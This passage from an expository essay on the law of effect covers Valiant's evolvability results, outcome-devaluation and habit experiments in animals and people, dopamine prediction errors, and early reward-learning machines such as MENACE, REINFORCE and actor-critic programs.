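Now suppose Maria sees none of the settings. She can only propose a rule and find out what proportion of settings it gets right. This table shows what the lamp does in all eight settings, and what three wrong rules predict, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

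| Switches 1, 2, 3 | Lamp (1 and 3) | Only 1 | 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Settings right | | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The other four wrong rules also get exactly half the settings right. Two different parity rules disagree whenever an odd number of the switches that only one of them counts are up, which is true of half the settings. The rule "only switch 1" is partly correct, but it scores the same as "only switch 2", which is entirely wrong. The scores therefore give no guidance to a process that keeps the better-scoring rules and modifies them, until it happens to produce the right one.

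Maria could try all eight rules with three switches, but with fifty there are about a million billion. A computer testing a million rules a second would need about 36 years to try them all, whereas a little over fifty random observations are normally enough to solve the equations. Guessing rules of some other kind barely helps, because no rule of any kind can agree with more than 25 parity rules on at least 60 per cent of the settings.

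### What evolution can learn

In *Evolvability*, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant (2009) asks which mechanisms could evolve by natural selection in populations of realistic size and in a realistic time. He imagines an organism that has to respond to many conditions at once, such as a cell that makes a protein or not depending on which other proteins are present. Every combination of conditions has a best response. The organism gains a point whenever it gives that response and loses one whenever it doesn't, and selection depends only on the total.

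In each generation a limited number of mutants compete, and one that does clearly better than the current type replaces it. If none does, a mutant that does about as well may replace it. Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if this process gets close to the best rule from any starting point, and if the population and number of generations it needs grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of conditions. With fifty conditions, for example, the second power is 2,500, while there are two to the fiftieth power parity rules.

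Valiant proves that some useful rules, such as "make the protein only if these three others are present", are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common. A cell that always makes the protein is wrong seven times in eight. A mutant that makes it whenever a particular one of the three is present is wrong three times in eight, so selection favours it. A mutant that relies on an irrelevant fourth protein instead is wrong half the time, which still improves on the original, and later mutations can replace the irrelevant protein with a right one. Parity rules lack this gradual improvement, and Valiant proves that they are not evolvable, although they are learnable from examples. He admits that they may look biologically unnatural, but replies that his theory predicts this.

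Vitaly Feldman then determined exactly how restrictive Valiant's model is. According to *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions*, the evolvable rules are those that a learner could find quickly if it could ask only how well a proposed rule performs on average. This excludes other rules besides the one for hallway lamps. A linear separator, for example, adds up pieces of evidence, gives some more weight than others, and responds when the total is high enough. Such rules can be learned quickly from examples, but Kanade (2011), in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*, reports that Feldman showed they are not evolvable if the mechanism has to work however common the various conditions are.

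The limits also depend on how responses are scored. In *Evolvability* a response is either right or wrong. Feldman showed in *A complete characterization of statistical query learning with applications to evolvability* that many more rules can evolve when responses come in degrees and larger errors are penalised disproportionately more. Parity rules still cannot evolve, at least when all settings are equally common.

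### How this bears on Dennett's claim

The dog that counts bells and dinners learns without selecting, but selection could have reached nearly the same estimate. The panel with fifty switches is a stronger counterexample to the claim that all learning is generate-and-test, because solving the equations finds a rule that selection by overall score could not find in a reasonable time.

Dennett could reply that solving the equations is a kind of testing, since each of Maria's observations eliminates possible rules. The first leaves four of the eight, the second leaves two, and the third leaves one. She could have listed all eight and crossed them off, but nobody could list the rules for fifty switches. The method works for fifty switches only because it never generates the rules one by one, so Dennett could call it generate-and-test only by counting candidates that were never generated.

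The weaker claim, that every learner has selection somewhere in its ancestry, is consistent with Valiant's theorem. The theorem shows that selection cannot find one particular parity rule among all the others, but evolving a brain that can learn many kinds of rule is a different problem. Valiant suggests that evolution proceeds in stages, each of which makes the next one possible. Natural selection could therefore have produced creatures that learn things selection could never have found directly.

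These results also don't rule out learning parity rules from reward. Suppose Maria sees the switches and gets a coin whenever she correctly predicts whether the lamp is on. Since there are only two possible answers, she can work out what the lamp did from whether she gets a coin, and write down the equation as before. A learner of Thorndike's kind, which strengthens a separate response to each pattern of switches, would also master all eight patterns. With fifty switches, it would almost never meet the same pattern twice, so it would have to guess nearly every time. Both learners get enough information from the reward, but only Maria combines what she learned from different patterns.

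Solving equations depends on accurate observations. If Maria misread the lamp on her third observation and thought it was on, she would conclude that only switch 2 controls it, which is wrong about every switch. Nobody knows a fast way to find the rule when there are many switches and even a small share of random errors. Selection by average score is much less affected by mistakes, because a few errors hardly change an average. Animals often have to learn from unreliable experience, so trial and error may suit them even if solving equations would be faster with accurate observations. This is a reason to expect a good deal of selection in animal learning. But Dennett's claim was about every possible learner, so the example of one lamp with fifty switches is enough to cast doubt on it.

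## Reward, goals and habits in animals and people since 1981

Valiant's theorem limits what selection could find, but it doesn't settle what a rat learns when pressing a lever brings it food. On Thorndike's theory, the food strengthens a bond between the sight of the lever and the act of pressing it. Tolman thought the rat learns that pressing brings food. Both theories predict that a rewarded rat will press more, so watching it during training can't show which is right. Experimenters tested the theories against each other by making the food unappealing after training.

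### Making the reward unattractive

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. The rats also received another food that did not depend on pressing. After training, the experimenters let some rats eat the pellets and then injected those rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Over several pairings, these rats ate fewer and fewer pellets. Rats in a comparison group had the pellets and the illness at separate times, and kept more of their appetite for the pellets. The experimenters then let the rats press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced food. The rats that had turned against the pellets pressed less than the others.

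The procedure is called outcome devaluation. If reward only stamps in a response, the rat should keep pressing until a press brings it a pellet it no longer wants. The illness followed eating, not pressing, so the bond between lever and press should have been as strong as before. The test has to withhold the pellets because Thorndike's theory also predicts pressing to decline once they return. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference between them.

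Some rats do behave as Thorndike would have predicted. In *Stimulus control of habits*, a study of rats with two levers, rats that had been made ill by sugar pellets pressed about as much as healthy ones while no pellets came, but pressed less when pellets returned. Drummond and Niv (2024) add that Tolman's theory also predicts that a rat that knows what pressing is for should stop when pressing no longer produces pellets, even if it still likes them.

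The 1981 result counts against the claim that reward works only by strengthening bonds between situations and movements, and so against Thorndike's form of the sufficiency claim. The law still holds as a generalisation about behaviour, because the rats had learned to press when pressing brought food. Skinner's position is harder to refute this way, because he defines a reinforcer without referring to a bond. But he would have to explain how an illness that never followed a press could change how often the rat pressed.

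### When an action becomes a habit

The rats in these experiments had only moderate training. Adams (1982), in *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation*, reported that after extensive training, rats go on pressing the lever for pellets they no longer want. Psychologists call an action a habit if the situation triggers it regardless of the outcome's current value, and goal-directed if it changes with that value. Thorndike's theory therefore fits a well-practised rat much better than one that has recently learned the task.

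Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe two exceptions in rats. Entering the food tray can remain goal-directed when pressing the lever has become a habit, though they consider this evidence less persuasive. Rats that can perform two actions for two different foods also remain goal-directed after extensive training. But a choice between rewards does not always prevent habits, at least in mice. Bar Or and Klavir (2021), in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, trained mice extensively with two levers and two rewards, and found that the mice no longer adjusted a heavily practised action when its reward was devalued.

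Brain damage can disrupt one kind of control and leave the other. Rats with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, still learn to press but remain sensitive to devaluation after long training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, makes even moderately trained pressing insensitive to devaluation. Each kind of control can apparently take over when the other is missing, so one learning process that merely grows stronger with practice is unlikely to explain both.

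Habits of this kind have been hard to produce in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, 16 of them for one day and 15 for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. In a later test, those trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to get such an effect, all unsuccessful. In one, 74 Cambridge students learned to avoid mild shocks to their wrists by pressing foot pedals. A white rectangle on the left of the screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, one on the right warned of a shock to the right wrist, and one in the centre meant that no shock was coming. One group had six training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from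 one wrist, told the students so, and watched whether they still pressed that pedal. Longer training did not produce stronger habits here, in a similar experiment with loud noise, in a task with rewards, or in two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment.

The samples in these attempts were not obviously too small. Judging by the size of Tricomi's effect, a total of 16 people should have given an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and de Wit and colleagues aimed for at least 24 in each group. But 99 trials in one sitting is little practice compared with years of driving to work, and someone who has just watched an experimenter disconnect the electrodes has good reason to think before pressing.

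Later experimenters have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a game that people played on their phones in daily life. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation, as it does with rats. But the most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had more practice and more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses after a session of about an hour, but the experimenters had to exclude about half the participants in one version and 30 per cent in another. People can apparently form habits in experiments, but the amount of reward they have had does not reliably predict whether they will.

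Failing a devaluation test does not always indicate a strong habit either. De Wit and colleagues point out that a person may fail because her habits are strong or because she is bad at acting on her goals, and her score would be the same in both cases. The method of devaluation also matters. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments in which signals for a reward prompt people or animals to work for it. Letting them eat their fill of the reward left these responses unchanged, but making it completely worthless disrupted them considerably. Some apparent habits may therefore be goal-directed actions whose reward has not lost enough of its value. *Investigating habits* describes a similar problem in experiments on classical conditioning, where the result can depend on how the experimenter devalues the reward and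 which response she measures.

### Tests for belief and desire

Heyes criticised Dennett's guidelines for attributing beliefs to animals, then worked with Dickinson on new ones. In 1990 they proposed that an animal's action deserves an intentional explanation only if experiments show that it results from a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will cause that outcome. To test for the belief, an experimenter changes whether the action produces the outcome. To test for the desire, she changes how much the animal wants the outcome, as Adams and Dickinson did. Unless the action adjusts to both changes, she has no grounds for explaining it by belief and desire.

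Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway with a food bowl that moved away when they approached and came closer when they retreated. A chick that wanted food and believed that walking away brought it should have walked away, but the chicks kept chasing the bowl. On this test, their approach looks purposeful but does not rest on a belief about what approaching causes.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment can test a belief by itself. If an animal doesn't behave as expected, it may lack the belief, or the experimenter may be wrong about what else it believes or wants. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) agreed and gave an example from Dickinson's own work. When rats have learned to work for sugar solution while hungry, making them thirsty changes how hard they work only if they have already drunk the solution and eaten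 food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might conclude that the rats didn't want the solution, when they hadn't learned what it was worth to them when thirsty.

This detail suggests that devaluation does not bypass reward entirely. The rats needed direct experience of what the lever produced before they changed how much they pressed it, though they did not need to press it while thirsty. Contact with a reward can thus teach an animal how much to want it without strengthening any action.

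Allen and Bekoff also objected that Hershberger's chicks got food about 30 per cent of the time, which might have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching the bowl worked. Heyes and Dickinson replied with the record of a pigeon that lost its food whenever it pecked a signal. At first the bird pecked on every trial and got nothing, so the signal stopped predicting food and the pecking died out. Once it stopped pecking, food followed the signal again and the pecking returned. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had believed that pecking brought food, a run of meals without pecking should have weakened that belief, but those meals brought the pecking back.

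The reply is convincing for the pigeon, whose behaviour looks like classical conditioning. It is less effective against Allen and Bekoff's further suggestion that an animal might have beliefs that do not show up as sensible action, such as, perhaps, a bee's map of its surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anybody could tell such a belief from an inner state that represents nothing. That is a good reason to withhold judgement about whether the bee has beliefs, but not to deny that it does. Similarly, a rat whose lever pressing has become a habit may still know what the lever does but not be using that knowledge.

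Heyes and Dickinson also rejected any appeal to evolution here. They wanted to know whether the individual animal's psychological processes are rational, and natural selection can make behaviour look rational in ordinary surroundings without any rational process behind it. Testing for such a process requires putting the animal where its actions no longer have their usual results, as Hershberger did. On this point Heyes and Dickinson are much closer to Dretske, who required the individual to have learned, than to Dennett.

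The devaluation experiments also bear on Dennett's argument against replacing beliefs with reward histories. A behaviourist could say that the rat has two histories, one in which presses brought pellets and another in which illness followed pellets. Both involve pellets, so they share something one can describe without mentioning beliefs, unlike the histories of people who hand over their wallets. But the rat has to combine the two histories before the combination has ever affected a press. It can do this if it expects pellets from pressing and no longer wants them, but not if its presses are only strengthened or weakened by what has followed them.

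### A proposal to drop the law altogether

The psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner had raised the chimpanzee Washoe much like a human child and taught her signs from American Sign Language. In *Feedforward versus feedbackward*, Gardner and Gardner (1988) argued that the law of effect is wrong even about rats and pigeons. They rejected both Thorndike's bonds and the rival view that animals form expectations from past consequences. They thought the results of operant conditioning appear regardless of the consequences of an animal's responses, and often in spite of them.

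A thermostat works by feedback, because the heater's effect on the room controls the heater. In a feedforward system, earlier events control the action. If an animal works this way, food and the signals for food evoke behaviour directly, whatever the behaviour then achieves. Pigeons that peck a lit key even when pecking loses them their grain are good evidence for such a process. The Gardners thought it would also explain useful learning, and pointed to their success in teaching well-fed children and chimpanzees.

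They also argued, more radically, that every experiment designed to isolate the effect of consequences contains the same error. The error is easiest to see in a yoked experiment, in which one rat earns food by pressing and its partner gets food at the same moments whatever it does. If the first rat presses more, the consequences of its presses seem to be the reason. But suppose food makes an alert rat press four extra times in the next minute and has no effect on a drowsy one. The first rat always gets its food just after pressing, when it is alert. If its partner is alert only half the time, food produces an average of four extra presses in the first rat and two in the second, although neither has learned anything.

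This is a sound warning about yoked experiments, but the Gardners went too far in claiming that the error "vitiates all possible versions" of the design. In a devaluation experiment, the experimenter, not the rat, decides which rats will develop an aversion to the pellets, and the rats get no food during the test that could excite them. A defender of feedforward could still say that the lever had become a signal for food, so illness made the lever less attractive. Dickinson and colleagues answered that objection in 1996 with rats that pushed a single pole one way for one food and the other way for another. The rats pushed less in the direction that had produced a devalued food, even though both responses used the same pole.

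The September 1988 issue of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* contained the article, more than a dozen replies to it, and Dennett's summary of his book *The Intentional Stance*. Skinner wrote one of the replies, and Dickinson wrote another with the learning theorist Nicholas Mackintosh. Edward Wasserman wrote about bias in yoked experiments. A. Charles Catania and Eliot Shimoff called their reply "Why contingencies won't go away", and John Odling-Smee and Henry Plotkin asked in their title whether Washoe had taught the Gardners by feedback. Allen Gardner still thought twelve years later, in his commentary *Feeding forward versus feeding backward* (Gardner, 2000), that newer work in ethology and computer science had superseded the traditional scheme.

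The Gardners' challenge is the only one since 1981 that would overturn even the modest claim that the law of effect is true of some learning. Their evidence shows that animals do much that the law can't explain, but the behaviour of the rats with the pole is hard to explain unless the consequences of an action affect whether the rats repeat it.

### Stored values and planning

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed a mathematical explanation of why an animal should have both habits and goals. They took two methods from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards for its actions. A model-free learner stores one number for each action in each situation, an estimate of the reward the action will eventually bring. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and what each result is worth, and uses this to calculate the value of an action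 when it has to choose.

Suppose a rat has to press a lever and then go to a tray to eat a pellet worth 1. A model-free rat starts with a value of 0 for both actions. On each trial it moves the value of pressing halfway towards the current value of going to the tray, and then moves the value of going to the tray halfway towards 1. After the first pellet, going to the tray has a value of 0.5, but pressing is still at 0. After the second, the values are 0.75 and 0.25, and after the third they are 0.875 and 0.5. The effect of the reward reaches only one action further back on each trial. A model-based rat, by contrast, can work out that pressing is worth doing after seeing a press produce a pellet once.

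If illness now makes the pellets worthless, the model-based rat follows the steps from lever to pellet and calculates that pressing is worth 0. The model-free rat still has a value of 0.5 stored for pressing. That value is stored without any link to pellets, so the illness cannot change it until the rat presses again and finds the result worth less than expected. The model-based rat behaves like a rat with moderate training, and the model-free rat behaves like one with a habit.

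Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain uses whichever estimate is more certain at the time. Early in training, the model-based estimate is more certain because it makes better use of limited experience. With practice, the stored values become reliable, while each step of planning still adds some error. Pressing is one step further from the food than going to the tray, so it becomes a habit first. With two levers and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, so the stored values stay uncertain for longer. The theory therefore accounts for the two exceptions as well as the main result, but it was built to do so, and the switch to habit depends on an assumption about how much error planning introduces.

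Eder and Dignath raise a problem for any theory with two systems. If something has to decide when to override a habit, one can ask "what controls the controller?", and the answer may need yet another controller. Dennett would have recognised such a controller as a homunculus. A controller that only compares two measures of uncertainty is simple enough to avoid this problem, if the brain really has those measures.

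*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, a paper on how people interpret one another's behaviour, treats model-free learning as the modern version of the law of effect. The two are similar, but a model-free learner compares the estimated rewards of different actions, while Thorndike's bond contains no estimate of reward. Neither includes what the reward is. If model-free learning is the law of effect, the law describes only one of two systems, and the sufficiency claim is false.

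The model-based system fits Dennett's argument only partly. When it works out where several actions would lead and picks the best, it resembles a Popperian creature, and passing a devaluation test comes closer to Godfrey-Smith's standard for such a creature than avoiding a bad smell does. But it can learn what each action leads to by counting, as the dog counts bells and dinners. Generating and testing would then explain how the creature chooses, but not how it learned what its actions lead to.

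Researchers also dispute whether habits are model-free. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, propose that a habit is a sequence of actions that the goal-directed system selects as a single unit. Someone who sets out for work may drive the whole familiar route on a day when she meant to stop at the post office. She would make this mistake because she had launched the whole sequence, and she would not need a stored value for each turn. Human data give mixed support to the model-free account. In the phone game, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour, the reverse of what the theory predicts. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, people with a larger working memory scored as more model-based on a standard task, with a correlation of about 0.4. A low score may therefore partly reflect limited working memory rather than a strong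 habit.

### Dopamine and surprise

The main reason to take model-free learning seriously as a theory of the brain is the behaviour of dopamine cells. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from these cells in monkeys and found that an unexpected drop of juice made the cells fire strongly. Once a signal regularly came before the juice, the cells fired at the signal instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing briefly dropped below its normal rate.

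These responses match a quantity in model-free learning called the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. If V is the expected reward, r the actual one and a the learning rate,

V becomes V + a(r − V).

If the predicted reward V is 0.6 and the learning rate a is 0.1, a reward of 1 gives an error of 0.4 and raises V to 0.64. No reward gives an error of −0.6 and lowers V to 0.54. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains that the same signal can therefore both raise and lower the value of whatever came before it. A fully expected reward produces no error, so V stays the same. This modifies Thorndike's law, in which satisfaction strengthens a connection whether or not it is expected.

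Dopamine also responds to surprises unrelated to reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats that were learning which neutral signals followed one another, before any signal had been linked to food. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting these signals and, later, in predicting reward. Such learning resembles latent learning, so dopamine may support the kind of knowledge that Tolman cited against the law of effect.

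In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a more thorough alternative, known as ANCCR. It holds that an animal looks back from each reward and learns how often a signal came before it, whereas on the usual account the animal learns how often a reward follows the signal. These frequencies can differ greatly. If a light comes on 100 times, food follows ten times, and there is no other food, then food follows the light 10 per cent of the time but the light comes before every meal. Under ANCCR, dopamine marks an event as a likely cause of something important. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, the memory that lets an animal look back in this model lasts longer when rewards are further apart.

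This predicts, unusually, that animals given fewer, more widely spaced rewards can learn about as much in the same time. If one mouse gets a signal and a reward every minute for an hour and another gets them every ten minutes, the first has 60 chances to learn and the second has six. A rule with a fixed learning rate therefore predicts that the first will learn far more. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn about the same amount in a given time, because each pairing teaches them more when rewards are rare. This held for both behaviour and dopamine. The finding counts against any theory in which each reward has a fixed effect, including the simple formulas for the law of effect, unless the learning rate can change with the interval between rewards.

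Supporters of the prediction error cite experiments in which food also arrives without the usual signal as an objection. Such extra food normally weakens an animal's response to the signal. Qian and colleagues found that the response weakened less if a second signal announced the extra food, and argued that only a forward-looking account explains this. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may treat the two signals as alike because both come before food. Every reward would then still follow a signal of the same general kind, which would protect the original association. This could be right, but the added assumption needs separate evidence.

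Most of this dispute is about classical conditioning, where the animal's actions don't affect the reward. Both sides accept that animals repeat actions that bring food. They disagree about whether the brain implements the law of effect as model-free learning suggests, with dopamine slightly strengthening an action each time its result is better than expected.

### Habits without reward

Even if animals have habits, reward may not form them. In 2019 Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig published a model in which an action becomes habitual through repetition, whatever its results. Thorndike had given up this idea, the law of exercise, around 1930. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* presents the laws of effect and exercise as rival explanations of morning routines, since people may repeat a routine because it brings good results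 or merely because they have followed it before.

A small change to Bush and Mosteller's formula expresses the difference. In their formula, an action gains strength only after a reward. In a value-free habit, the strength h of an action becomes h + a(1 − h) every time the person performs it, rewarded or not, while the strengths of the alternatives shrink. This rule cannot find good actions by itself. If somebody presses three keys equally often, each strength stays near a third, even if only one key is rewarded. But if another part of her mind remembers the right key and makes her press it 80 per cent of the time, its strength rises to about 0.8. The habit then favours the rewarded key, although the rule uses no information about reward.

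The term 1 − h is an action prediction error, the difference between the action performed and how strongly the habit predicted it. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for such a signal in mice. Each mouse heard a cluster of tones and was rewarded for going to one side if the tones were mostly low and to the other if they were mostly high. The experimenters measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rear part of a brain structure involved in habits.

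Dopamine there rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. It did not respond to the sounds or to unusually large or small rewards. The rise shrank as the mouse learned which movement went with which sound, and grew again when the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, although the movement was the same. This pattern is expected of an action prediction error. Dopamine in another part of the striatum showed the opposite pattern and followed reward.

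Greenstreet and colleagues then triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice chose a side. Over a session, the mice became more likely to choose that side when they heard the sound. Triggering the release when the reward was due had no such effect. The mice also did not seek out a place where the experimenters triggered it, so it doesn't seem to have been pleasant. Mice with damage to the region learned the task more slowly than other mice and never became as good at it. Switching off the region's output cells had no significant effect early in training, but consistently disrupted choices once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65 per cent of the time.

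A simulated mouse with only the value-free system kept choosing at random. One with only reward learning mastered the task, and one with both systems learned it faster. Reward learning therefore seems to find the right action, and repetition then preserves it. The habit system depends on reward learning much as the copiers in Rogers's model depend on others. The signal itself calls for some caution, because the same region also responds to threats and the experimenters could not say how it serves both purposes.

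People may learn even simple tasks without the gradual reward learning that most models assume. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*, analysed seven datasets from 594 people. They had to learn which of three keys went with each picture, and saw after every press whether they were right. In each block they learned two to six pictures at once, each shown ten to fifteen times. People could remember the answers for two or three pictures, but with six they had to rely more on some slower process.

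Collins examined which wrong keys people pressed. Suppose the second key is right for a picture of a cat, and someone has already pressed the first key three times and the third key once. If failures weaken an action, her next mistake should more often be the third key than the first. With few pictures, people did avoid their earlier mistakes. With six pictures, they showed no sign of avoiding them in four of the five data sets that included that many. Late in learning, people in two data sets tended to repeat the mistake they had made more often.

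No combination of working memory and ordinary reward learning that Collins tried reproduced this pattern. The best model combined a fast but short-lived memory that used the feedback with a slow habit that treated "incorrect" exactly like "correct". She found the same in 34 people who sometimes received misleading feedback, which should make gradual learning from reward more useful. Researchers may have missed this because, in simulations with only two options, a habit guided by memory produces nearly the same choices as reward learning.

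Collins does not claim to rule out reward learning everywhere. It might contribute more to other tasks, and a version she did not consider might explain the mistakes. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* provides related evidence from people choosing among four keys to earn points. In the best model, a new reward replaced the remembered value of the chosen key instead of adjusting it slightly. Recent rewards also raised the values of the other keys. The last reward would then encourage a person to repeat her choice, while earlier ones would encourage her to switch, which no simple version of the law of effect predicts.

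In *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)*, people rated 80 kinds of everyday behaviour, and the more habitual ones were generally more rewarding. This doesn't show that reward strengthens habits directly, since people repeat what they enjoy, and value-free habits, which strengthen through repetition alone, would produce the same correlation.

If Collins is right, the law of effect still describes what her participants did, because they became more likely to press the keys that had been correct. It would be wrong about the mechanism, since no process gradually strengthened those presses according to their results. This does not threaten Dennett's necessity claim, because a person who meets a new picture cannot know the right key and has to try one and remember whether it worked.

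## Machines that learn from reward

A programmer can write the law of effect into a machine and see what it learns, whereas psychologists have to infer what a reward does to a rat from its later behaviour. Dennett turned to computers in 1975 for this reason. Programmers have since built machines that resemble each stage of his evolutionary story, from creatures that learn only by acting to creatures that acquire better ways of learning.

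### A machine made of matchboxes

One of the earliest such machines was MENACE, a set of matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses, described in Michie (1963), *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*. Each of its 287 boxes stood for one position that the opening player can face, counting rotations and mirror images as the same. (Popular accounts such as Chalkdust's *Menace* give 304 boxes.) A box held beads of several colours, one colour for each available move. The operator shook the box for the current position and tilted it forwards, and the colour of the first bead to reach the front determined the machine's move.

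After a win, the operator added three beads of the colour that had come out of each box the machine had used. After a draw the operator added one, and after a loss removed the bead that had come out. The opening box started with four beads each for a corner, a side and the centre. If a centre bead came out and the machine won, the box then held seven centre beads out of 15, and the probability of opening in the centre rose from 0.33 to 0.47. If the machine lost, the box held three out of 11, and the probability fell to 0.27.

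Boxes for later moves held fewer beads of each colour, so each result changed the probabilities of those moves more. Michie wanted this because the last moves probably affected the result most. Where a box held one bead for each of three moves, a win doubled the probability of the chosen move to 0.67, and a loss removed that move permanently.

The beads work like the running totals of payoffs in one of the formulas for the law of effect, except that Michie kept the half of the law about discomfort, which Thorndike had abandoned. The machine is clearly a Skinnerian creature, since it can find out that a move is bad only by making it. It also meets Dennett's requirement that the basic parts do only what "any fool can do", because the operator doesn't need to know how to play well. But Michie had to decide that a win was worth three beads, whereas in Dennett's account such values come from natural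 selection.

Michie then had the machine simulated on a Pegasus 2 computer, which played about a game a second. When both sides learned, they played almost like experts after a few hundred games. A side that learned against random moves never became infallible. Michie thought the rewards and punishments were too strong, so the machine "jumped to premature conclusions", much as a rat that follows Cross's rule can settle on the worse lever.

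He also changed what counted as a reward. The revised program compared each new result with an average of its past results, so a draw strengthened the moves that led to it if the program usually lost, and weakened them if it usually won. Dopamine cells seem to signal a reward prediction error, which is based on a similar comparison.

### From boxes to policy gradients

Nobody could build a matchbox for every position in chess. Modern programs use a neural network instead, a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns a description of the situation into a probability for each action. In 1992 Ronald Williams published a family of rules, which he called REINFORCE, for adjusting the weights by reward. If θ is one of the weights,

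θ becomes θ + a(r − b) × slope.

Here a is the learning rate, r is the reward, and b is a baseline such as the average past reward. The slope is how fast the logarithm of the chosen action's probability increases with θ. If the reward is above the baseline, the rule adjusts every weight to make the action more likely, and if it is below, the rule adjusts them the other way. Programmers call this a policy gradient, because a policy is a way of choosing actions and a gradient is a slope.

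In the simplest case, a program has two levers and one weight, θ, and it presses the left lever with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope is 1 − p for a left press and −p for a right one. In this example, θ starts at 0, so p is 0.5, and the learning rate is 1 and the baseline 0.6. If the program presses left and gets a reward of 1, θ rises by (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2, and p rises to 0.55. If it gets a reward of only 0.2, θ falls by 0.2 and p falls to 0.45. On average, θ changes by p times the difference between the left lever's reward and the overall average reward. The replicator equation uses the same expression for the change in the probability rather than in the weight.

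Each weight in a network affects the program's choices in many situations, so a reward in one position also changes what the program would do in positions it has never encountered. Dennett complained that behaviourists explained new acts by rewards for something "relevantly similar" without saying in advance what counted as similar. With a network, an engineer can calculate before any test which situations a given reward will affect.

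The program tries out actions, but it calculates which way to move each weight instead of trying out different values. This meets Dennett's requirement, because he required generate-and-test on only one level.

### The critic

REINFORCE in its basic form credits every move in a game with the final result. If a chess program plays 39 good moves and one terrible one and loses, all 40 become less likely. The program still improves, because good moves turn up more often in games it wins, but it improves slowly.

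An actor-critic program has two parts that learn. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward is still to come. If V is the critic's prediction and r is any reward that has just arrived, the program calculates after each move

error = r + V(new situation) − V(old situation).

The actor uses this error in place of r − b, and the critic uses it to correct its prediction for the previous situation. Suppose the critic predicts a 0.5 chance of winning, then a 0.8 chance at the program's next turn. The error is 0.3, so the program strengthens its move immediately, before anyone has won. If a blunder then lowers the prediction to 0.1, the error is −0.7, and the program weakens the blunder but not the earlier move. In 1983 Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson used this design to balance a pole on a simulated cart. The only outside signal came when the pole fell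 or the cart reached the end of its track.

The critic has several features of Dennett's inner environment, which selects among possible ways of controlling behaviour. It is inside the learner and strengthens or weakens actions before their results in the outside world are known. But the basic critic evaluates a move only after the program has made it. A monkey with such a critic would learn that a jump was a mistake while still in the air, when it is too late to stay on the branch.

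In some designs the critic scores every available action, so the program can use the scores before choosing. This fits the wording of Dennett's 1975 definition but doesn't meet Godfrey-Smith's standard for inner selection, because the critic supplies a stored score without computing what the action would lead to.

The critic learns by comparing each prediction with what follows and correcting it, rather than by trial and error. A dog might learn how often a bell means dinner in much the same way. Dennett argued that a learner has to reject bad candidates by standards it already has. In these programs, the critic supplies the standard, which improves through a process that doesn't test candidates.

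### Letting evolution choose the goals

In most programs, a designer decides what to reward. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Their study is close to a direct test of Dennett's story about creatures that inherit their reinforcers.

Their simulated creatures live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls. Each creature inherits two small neural networks. One chooses its moves and can change through learning. The other stays fixed for life and rates how good the current situation is with a single number. If that number rises after a move, the creature becomes more likely to make the move in similar situations, and if it falls, less likely. The program does not specify that food is good. A creature might even inherit a network that rates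 being near carnivores highly, but it would then learn to approach them and be unlikely to leave many descendants.

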